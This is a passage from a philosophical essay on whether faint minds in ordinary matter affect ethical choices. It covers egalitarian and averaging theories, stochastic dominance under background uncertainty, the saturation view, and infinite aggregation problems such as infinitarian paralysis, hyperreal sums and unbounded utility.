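The newcomer hardly changes D, so this amount doesn't depend on who else joins. The theory is then additive, and f gives the value of each person. More generally, Tarsney and Thomas show that egalitarian theories of this type approach prioritarian ones, provided that benefiting someone never makes things worse, and neither does transferring welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one who stays worse off.

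Suppose α is ¼, and consider two backgrounds of faint minds in matter whose welfare cancels perfectly. In the first, every faint mind has a welfare of almost exactly 0, as when a low weight scales down a whole individual's welfare. There is then no gap within D, and the gap between a newcomer and the background is |w|. So f(w) is w/2 for happy people and 3w/2 for unhappy ones, which means the egalitarian counts suffering three times as much as happiness.

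In the other background, half the minds are at −10 and half at +10, as can happen if a low weight means that each mind counts as a fraction of a person. For any w between −10 and 10, the average gap between the newcomer and the background minds is 10, and so is the average gap among the background minds themselves. This gives f(w) = w − 5 + 2.5 = w − 2.5. The egalitarian now acts like a critical-level utilitarian with a critical level of 2.5, and so would regret the birth of someone with a welfare of 2, which they would have welcomed against the first background. An egalitarian would therefore need to know how spread out the faint minds' welfare is, as well as whether it cancels out.

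Some egalitarians instead weight people's welfare by rank. On geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, the worst-off person's welfare is multiplied by β, the next person's by β², and so on, with β between 0 and 1. Suppose 100 people in the background have a welfare of 100, β is 0.9, and we can add either two people at 99 or one at 98 and one at 1,000. On this theory, it is better to add the two people at 99, because the person at 1,000 ranks above everybody else and counts for almost nothing. As the background grows, the theory approaches one that gives absolute priority to the worse off and treats the best life in the background as the critical level. If matter contained minds in perfect bliss, adding any ordinary happy life could make the world worse. Tarsney and Thomas say such results seem "crazy" to them and take the results as a reason to doubt the theory.

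### Minds too far away to matter

Average utilitarianism has the strange implication that a couple deciding whether to have a child should need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were, and even the average welfare of hydrogen. A defender of the view could avoid this by averaging only over individuals in the part of the universe that we can still influence, a rule Nick Bostrom calls a causal domain restriction.

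Tarsney and Thomas reply that counting only the people an agent can still affect gives up much of the appeal of caring about consequences, because an act could then count as an improvement while making the world as a whole worse. It can also set people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ann must create either one person at welfare 0 who will die before tomorrow or one person at −1 who will live tomorrow. Tomorrow, Bob must create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob will ignore that person, who will be in the past, and create the one person at 6. The average for Ann is then (0 + 6)/2 = 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will have to include them. He will then create the three people at 5, because that gives an average of 14/4 = 3.5, against 2.5 for the one person at 6. Ann therefore creates the person at −1. Yet both would have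 preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Bob, to this outcome, which averages 3.5 for both.

In any case, the restriction excludes the Egyptians but not any faint minds in rocks. The atoms in a wall will still be there tomorrow, so any faint minds in the wall are in the part of the universe that we can influence, even if nothing we do changes their welfare. By the estimates that Tarsney and Thomas cite, we could in principle reach about 20 billion of the 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe, so the restriction would leave roughly a twentieth of the matter.

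### An uncertain total that nobody can change

An unknown M, like a known one, doesn't affect the choices of a total utilitarian who always maximises expected value, because it adds the same amount to the expected value of both options. But many people think a cautious person may reasonably save one life for certain instead of taking an even chance of saving three. For such a person, uncertainty about M can matter even if they can't change M.

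Almost everybody accepts that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every x, it gives at least as high a probability of doing at least as well as x, and for some x it gives a higher probability. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give an even chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2, so it dominates the first. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes that avoiding dominated options is the only requirement, so any option is permissible unless another dominates it.

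On its own, this rule permits almost any degree of caution. For example, a gamble might save two lives if a coin lands heads and lose one if it lands tails. The gamble has a better chance of saving at least two lives, but doing nothing has a better chance of avoiding a loss, so neither dominates.

Suppose that what matters is the total value of the world, and that we are very uncertain about the part we can't affect. For any level x, the gamble raises the total from below x to at least x if the coin lands heads and the rest of the world is within 2 units below x. It drops the total below x if the coin lands tails and the rest of the world is at x or less than 1 unit above it. If our probabilities are spread so widely that, for every x, the rest of the world is more likely to be in the 2 units just below x than in the 1 unit just above it, the gamble improves our chance of reaching x. It therefore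 dominates doing nothing, so even the most cautious person must take it.

The spread of the background needn't be enormous. Tarsney uses a distribution that gives a 95% probability to values within 500 lives of zero and thins out exponentially. He changes the gamble so that it loses one life with a probability of one half and saves two with a probability of p. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523. If the prize is 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected value is positive above 0.00025, but the gamble dominates only above about 0.0030, more than ten times as high. The rule therefore comes close to maximising expected value for ordinary gambles and leaves more freedom to refuse long shots.

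With the same background, a clinic that has an even chance of saving 30 people or nobody dominates one that will save 10 people for certain. Either choice would be permissible without the background. So even if M is constant, uncertainty about it can make the safer choice impermissible.

However, this doesn't work with every kind of uncertainty. Suppose M is certain to lie between −10¹⁰ and +10¹⁰ people's worth of welfare, and ordinary welfare elsewhere is known. Doing nothing guarantees that the total won't fall below a certain minimum. A gamble that might lose a life doesn't guarantee this, so it can't dominate doing nothing. Tarsney's result needs a distribution with no lower limit, whose tails thin out no faster than exponentially.

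He gives several reasons to think that anyone who cares about total welfare should have such a distribution. On one prior used in cosmology, the probability of a universe of volume V falls only as V to the power −5/3, much more slowly than exponentially. If we are unsure which of several distributions is right, the one with the fattest tails dominates the mixture far from the centre. Faint minds strengthen this second reason, because people who take them seriously can't rule out weights many orders of magnitude above their best guess.

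Wider uncertainty about the background also makes it harder to justify refusing long shots. Tarsney considers a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a tiny chance of securing an astronomical number of future lives. If that chance is below a certain cutoff, nobody has to take the long shot, however large the prize. The cutoff is roughly one divided by the width, in lives, of the range that holds half our probability for the background's value. If that range is 10⁹ lives wide, the cutoff is around one in a billion. If counting faint minds widens it to 10²⁰ lives, the cutoff falls to around one in 10²⁰.

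The argument also assumes that the background is independent of whether the gamble succeeds. That assumption is natural for distant galaxies but can fail for minds implemented in ordinary matter. Suppose someone pays to relieve the pain of a brain emulation. The payment does good only if running the right computation is enough for having a mind, and M can be nonzero only if the same is true. The two are therefore not independent, and the simple calculation doesn't apply.

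### Experiences that crowd each other out

A newer theory makes the value of an experience depend on how many similar ones exist. The philosopher William MacAskill (2026) announced it in a forum post, and the full draft is Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). The theory places all possible kinds of experience on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each happy experience lights up its own point and a small area around it, and adds less light where the area is already bright. Suffering lights up a separate wheel in the same way, and the value of a world is the total brightness of its happy wheel minus that of its suffering wheel. A world of varied good lives is therefore better than a world that endlessly repeats the best of them.

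The theory isn't separable, and Forethought argues that no theory that values variety could be. But it violates separability only for experiences that are alike. If the experiences of two populations don't overlap, the value of both together is the sum of their values. So the Egyptians don't affect the value of our children's lives unless their experiences were very similar to our children's, and aliens probably don't either. The draft suggests that if someone had already created trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society, it would seem quite natural to take that into account before creating another.

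Pancomputationalism removes this protection. On that view, a wall contains experiences exactly like ours under some interpretation, so its faint minds light up every area that our lives could. How much this matters depends on how bright those areas already are. One of the draft's illustrative curves gives an area with x units of welfare a brightness of x/(x + 1). The first unit adds 0.5, while a unit added to an area that already has 99 adds about 0.0001, roughly 5,000 times less.

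Happy counterparts don't solve this problem, because the theory has separate limits for happiness and suffering. A wall with 99 units of agony and 99 of bliss has a net welfare of zero, but both kinds of experience are almost at their limits. The background's gross welfare therefore matters on this theory, as does its distribution among kinds of experience. If simpler experiences have more weight in matter, they approach their limits first, and relieving a simple pain counts for less than relieving an equally intense but more complicated one.

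Forethought calls a related difficulty the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the theory's handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. Suppose an area already holds 999 units of one kind of agony. Adding 1,000 more reduces the value of the world by only about 0.0005, while adding one barely happy experience of 0.001 units to a dark area raises it by about 0.001. On this theory, doing both would be better than doing neither. Commenting on MacAskill's post, Tobias Häberli objected that torture is no less bad for its victim because similar torture has happened elsewhere. He added that the value of what we do would depend on facts about distant aliens that we could probably never discover. Faint minds are nearby, but their weights are at least as hard to discover as those facts.

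The draft makes such cases rarer by assuming that brightness rises almost in proportion to welfare until there are perhaps 10³⁶ similar experiences. The atoms in the observable universe could supply that many copies of one kind of experience only if each had a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴ on that kind alone. If an atom has only 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's welfare in total, every area of the wheel is still almost dark, and M drops out of the decision nearly as completely as it does for a total utilitarian.

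## When the totals are infinite

Most of the sums so far have used the 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe. But space may be infinite, and then even 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's welfare per atom adds up to an infinite amount. The number of possible runs in a single rock can also be infinite. The earlier count was finite only because it fixed the number of computational states in advance. If any computation is allowed, three successive states of a rock can stand for three moments in the life of one person, of a city, of a thousand cities, and so on without end.

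### Adding in a different order

Suppose matter contains infinitely many minds at +1 and infinitely many at −1, so that the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. If we pair each happy mind with a suffering one, we get (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0, as the cancellation argument says. If we set one happy mind aside first, we get 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1. We could also take two happy minds for every suffering one:

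1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + …

If we repeatedly count two happy minds and then one suffering mind, the running total is 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and so on, and it grows without limit. Every suffering mind is still counted, since the tenth comes 30th in the list and the millionth comes three-millionth. If we instead count two suffering minds for every happy one, the total goes to minus infinity. The same minds give different totals in different orders, so infinite happiness minus infinite suffering has no definite value.

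One can match an infinite collection one to one with part of itself, as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on match 2, 4, 6 and so on. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, compares an infinite universe where 99% of the people on each planet are happy and 1% miserable with one where the proportions are reversed. We can match the two populations one to one, although the first universe is surely better. Likewise, if 99 of every 100 atoms in an infinite universe suffered and the other was happy, we could still pair each suffering atom with a happy one of its own, so such a pairing is no evidence that suffering and happiness balance.

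A defender of cancellation can reply that counterparts belong to the same rock, so we should add up the welfare in each rock first. If every rock's total is exactly zero, the total for infinitely many rocks is 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0. This convention is sensible, but it leaves no room for error. Any constant bias toward positive or negative welfare, however slight, makes the total infinite. Random imbalances no longer cancel out either, because over an endless series of atoms the running total swings ever further in both directions and never settles.

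### Infinitarian paralysis

Bostrom (*Infinite Ethics*, 2011) calls a world canonically infinite if, for some positive value ε, it contains infinitely many things worth at least ε and infinitely many worth −ε or less. People can do only a finite amount of good or harm, and adding a finite amount to an infinite one leaves it unchanged. So on any theory that adds up value across the world, ending a famine and causing one seem equally good. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. Averaging doesn't avoid it, because an act with finite effects can't change an average over infinitely many minds.

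If there is any chance that the world is infinite, the undefined total enters the expected value of every act. Bostrom thinks that cosmology makes an infinite world likely, and that a world with infinitely many planets would almost certainly contain infinitely many people. Ordinary welfare would then be enough to cause paralysis. Faint minds could cause it even with finitely many people. If atoms contain both happiness and suffering, an endless expanse of hydrogen around a single inhabited planet would be enough. Each atom's share could be tiny, as long as the shares didn't shrink towards zero from one atom to the next.

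The invariance argument also fails. If M is infinite with both the clinic and the library, it is in a sense the same either way, but M(A) − M(B) is undefined instead of zero, so we can no longer conclude that the clinic's total is 20 higher.

Bostrom considers acting as though the world were finite, because only then would our acts change its value. Feeding the starving would then be better than genocide, because it is better in a finite world and no worse in an infinite one. But this means giving up the rule of maximising the expected value of the world, so most writers have instead tried to fix the way value is added up.

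### Subtracting before adding

The infinities appear because we add up the welfare in each outcome before comparing the two. We could instead find the difference that the choice makes to each individual and then add the differences. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, study a rule of this kind. On their rule, one outcome is at least as good as another if adding the differences gives the same total in every order, and that total is zero or more, including plus infinity.

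On this rule, every atom whose welfare is the same under the clinic and the library contributes zero, and the people contribute 20, so the clinic is better however much happiness or suffering the atoms contain. But the invariance now has to hold for each atom individually. If an act moved one unit of welfare from every even-numbered atom to its odd-numbered neighbour, the differences would be +1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and the rule would not rank the outcomes. Applying the rule also requires matching each individual in one outcome to the corresponding individual in the other. This is easy for atoms but much harder for a mind that exists only under some reading of its molecules.

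No impartial rule can fill in all the missing verdicts. Suppose that in one outcome the even-numbered atoms are happy and the rest are neutral, while in a second the odd-numbered atoms are happy and the rest are neutral. Swapping atom 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on turns each outcome into the other, so an impartial rule must call them equally good or not compare them. A third outcome is like the first, except that atom 2 is also neutral. Swapping atom 1 with 4, 3 with 6, 5 with 8, and so on turns the second and third into each other, so the same holds for them. If the second outcome were equal to both of the others, the first and third would be equal to each other. But the third is worse than the first, because it is worse for atom 2 and better for nobody. So there is at least one of the others that the rule can't compare with the second outcome.

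Goodman and Lederman prove that their rule makes every comparison compatible with three principles, at least when each outcome has only finitely many levels of welfare. The first principle is that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The second is that rearranging individuals in the same way in both outcomes doesn't affect which is better, and the third is that mixing both outcomes in the same proportion with another outcome doesn't either. Anyone who wants more verdicts about matter has to give up one of these principles.

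### Sums over growing regions

One option is to give up indifference to where things are. On expansionist views, we compare the total welfare of the two outcomes inside a sphere that grows around some point. If one outcome's total is higher in every sphere beyond some size, that outcome is better. The clinic's total is higher by 20 in every large sphere that contains the town, so it is still better.

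On these views, we can also distinguish good matter from bad. In a universe where two atoms in three are happy and the rest neutral, every large sphere holds about twice as much happiness as in a universe where one in three is happy, even though we could turn either universe into the other by rearranging its atoms. Something like the cancellation argument then makes sense again, as the claim that the universe's average welfare per cubic metre is zero.

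But position now matters morally in a way that few people who care about total welfare would accept. Forethought points out that moving infinitely many identical utopian planets an inch closer together could outweigh any finite number of added dystopias, because it puts more welfare inside every large sphere. The starting point can matter too. Bostrom imagines a row of places worth …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, …. If we start at the place worth −1 and expand evenly in both directions, the running total is −1, −3, −5 and keeps falling. If we start two places to the right, it is 1, 3, 5 and keeps rising. If matter were like this row, whether it was good or bad overall would depend on where we started counting.

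Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite Aggregation*, accepts a view based on space and time because the alternative looks worse. We cannot hold both that a world gets better if every region gets better and that it gets better if every person does better, and Wilkinson argues that choosing the second principle leaves many realistic worlds incomparable. Regions have a further advantage for faint minds, since people who may disagree about how many minds are in a rock can still agree on where the rock is.

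### Infinite numbers that keep track of finite ones

Ord's repair assigns each infinite total a hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones, and each can be written as an endless list of ordinary numbers. The list 5, 5, 5, … is 5, while 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite number called ω. Ord takes the value of an endless sum to be the list of its running totals, so an endless row of atoms worth 1 each is worth ω, and a row worth 2 each is worth 2ω. If one atom in the first row gains 7, the row is worth ω + 7, so a finite change still changes the total.

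Two lists stand for the same number if they agree at a "large" set of places. A set that leaves out only finitely many places always counts as large. But if a set and its complement are both infinite, someone has to choose which of the two is large, and make all such choices consistently. For example, the running totals of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the sum equals 1 if the set of odd places is large and 0 if the set of even places is. Ord's example is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, which equals ω/2 + ½ on the first choice and −ω/2 on the second. If matter's welfare followed that pattern, M would be infinitely good or infinitely bad depending on a choice that no fact about the atoms would settle.

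Ord accepts only claims that hold under every choice. Adding 7 to one term of that sum raises it by exactly 7 under every choice, so the clinic's lead is exactly 20 even if nobody can say whether M is positive. This is about the best version of the invariance argument that an infinite universe allows, but it has the same weakness as the growing spheres. Infinitely many rearrangements can change the total, and in space the sum needs an origin. Ord concedes that the theory needs substantial further development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.

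Infinite totals also create a problem of fanaticism. Raising every atom's welfare by 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's would be worth 10⁻⁷⁰ω, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so would be worth more than any finite number of lives. Tiny weights can make the matter term negligible in a finite universe, but not in an infinite one if there is some chance of affecting infinitely many atoms.

Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that many of these repairs let us reason as if only the part of the universe we can affect existed, provided that part is finite. They add that in some improbable but possible physical scenarios our acts have infinite predictable effects, and that these scenarios remain a serious unsolved problem. Tomasik's permanent change to the vacuum would be one, if the vacuum lasted forever and had welfare in proportion to its energy. Bostrom makes a similar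 objection to counting only the effects of one's own acts. Relativity and current cosmology suggest that those effects are finite, but nobody should be completely certain of either, and the remaining chance of infinite effects makes the expected value undefined again.

Philosophers have not agreed on how to handle infinite totals. According to the survey *On infinite ethics*, the usual proposals either give no answer about a great many choices or conflict with attractive principles. Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, show that with infinitely many people, the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall conflicts with the principle that what is sure to turn out better is better. This conflict affects many theories besides utilitarianism. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that anyone who is rational and wants only what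 is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some more than others, and concludes that value is fundamentally relative to the agent. If that is right, people might be entitled to care more about their neighbours than about distant hydrogen, though not because the hydrogen's welfare cancels out.

### Weights that add up

The infinity inside a single rock is easier to control, because the weights of its interpretations can have a finite total. Suppose an interpretation has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, and that programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. For example, 0, 10, 110 and 111 could all be valid programs in the same language, but 0 and 01 couldn't. If a coin is tossed forever and the results are written as 0s and 1s, a particular program of n bits appears at the start with probability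 2⁻ⁿ. Since no program begins another, at most one can appear there, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. For the four programs above, they are ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1. Different interpretations have different shortest programs, so their weights also add up to at most 1, even though there are infinitely many. Without the self-delimiting rule, the 2ⁿ strings of each length n would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

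If no computation can be better than +100 or worse than −100, then the gross welfare of any system is at most 100. A sum with a finite gross total is the same whatever order its terms are added in, so a rock's net welfare is well defined.

But welfare may have no upper limit. Take the interpretation of a rock as a city of 2ⁿ contented people at three successive moments. Stating n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program takes some fixed number c, so the weight is about 2⁻ᶜ/n². If each person is worth 1, the interpretation contributes

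2ⁿ⁻ᶜ/n².

With c = 1,000, this is about a millionth when n is 1,000, but about 10²⁴ when n is 1,100, and it keeps growing. The size of the city grows much faster than the length of its description, so the sum is infinite. Replacing the contented people with miserable ones gives an infinite sum of suffering. Even if each city and its miserable counterpart had exactly the same weight, the total would depend on the order in which we added the cities.

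Giving long descriptions even less weight won't generally help. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proves this for an agent that is unsure what its environment will do. The agent must give each computable hypothesis that fits its evidence a probability above some positive, computable lower bound. The expected value of a computable utility function then converges only if the function is bounded.

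The proof uses B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function F can stay above B forever. If one did, a program could look up its own number p and output F(p), and B(p) would then be at least F(p). The probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset utilities that grow like B. Infinitely many terms of the expected-value sum are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum can't converge. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and choose between policies.

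Weights can replace probabilities in this argument. K isn't computable, but any program that states an interpretation gives a computable lower bound on its weight. Even weights like 2 to the power −2ᴷ would have such a bound, so they would fail too. The result applies to brains as well as rocks, since a brain can also be interpreted as an enormous city. If welfare is unbounded, a person's value is undefined both when they have a toothache and after a dentist has treated it.

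De Blanc suggests several ways out, including considering fewer hypotheses, but thinks a bounded utility function may be simplest. Fewer hypotheses here would mean fewer interpretations, which could be achieved, for example, by requiring each part of the computation to match a separate part of the system, as Chalmers does. A pebble has too few parts to meet that requirement for a city of 2¹¹⁰⁰ people. But Tomasik's scheme rules no interpretation out, so it needs the bound. Oddly, if the bound applies to each computation, a million people simulated by one program would share a single limit, while the same people on a million separate computers would each have their own.

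Bounding the welfare in each rock doesn't solve the problem if there are infinitely many rocks. Forethought's saturation theory instead bounds the value of the whole world, so every infinite world has a definite value. But if matter contains infinitely many experiences of some kind, that kind already contributes as much value as it can, and one more pleasure of that kind adds exactly nothing. Paralysis then returns for every kind of experience that matter contains in infinite numbers.

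We could also give a rock less weight the more bits it takes to find it, as Leuenberger does. If we number the planets and use about 2 log₂ n bits to pick out planet n, its weight is about 1/n², and the weights of infinitely many planets have a finite sum. But then people matter less if their location is harder to state. Bostrom rejects discounting by distance, and quotes Derek Parfit's remark that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts at some rate "n percent per yard". A discount for complicated locations isn't quite the same, but it could still make two patients in one ward count differently because of where their beds are.

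### Uncountably many minds on one computer

An argument posted on an online forum in 2025 derives an even larger infinity from an ordinary computer. Its inventor describes a hypervisor, a program that manages virtual machines (simulated computers running on a real one). Each virtual machine has a real number as its address, and a user can issue commands such as "start every machine from 0 to 10". The hypervisor runs only one virtual machine for the whole segment and makes a copy only if a later command splits the segment in two. But according to the interface, the user has started as many machines as there are points on a line, which is too many to number first, second, third and so on. If the program on them simulates a happy person, the user has apparently created uncountably many happy people on finite hardware.

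To answer the objection that identical people don't count separately, the inventor has the hypervisor work out a name from each address, so that the person at 3.14 says he is Charlie and the person at 1.41 says he is Peter. Another participant objects that only a few virtual machines are really running. The inventor replies that it is arbitrary to count minds at that level rather than at the level of the interface, the transistors or the electrons.

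The inventor treats the result as a reductio. If the happy people counted, every second spent on anything but creating them would be infinitely bad, and once they existed, nothing else would matter. He concludes that one must give up either utilitarianism or the idea that simulated minds matter morally.

A utilitarian who accepted this conclusion would have no reason to build the hypervisor. Its interface is only a way of describing a machine, and one can describe any computer that simulates a happy person as running the whole segment from 0 to 10. Under strong pancomputationalism, one can also describe a pebble this way. The infinite happiness would have existed all along, together with infinite suffering, and the utilitarian would be paralyzed rather than urgently obliged to write the software.

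Simplicity weights can keep the total finite, but only if they apply to each mind separately. There are only countably many finite programs, so almost all real numbers have no finite description. The people at those addresses get no weight, and the weights of the rest add up to a finite total. If the weight instead applies to the whole interpretation, as in Tomasik's formula, a computation with infinite value has a short description, and the product is infinite however small the weight. This is de Blanc's problem again, reached in a single step. It calls for the same remedy of bounding what one computation can be worth or restricting which interpretations count, and neither option requires denying that a simulated person matters.
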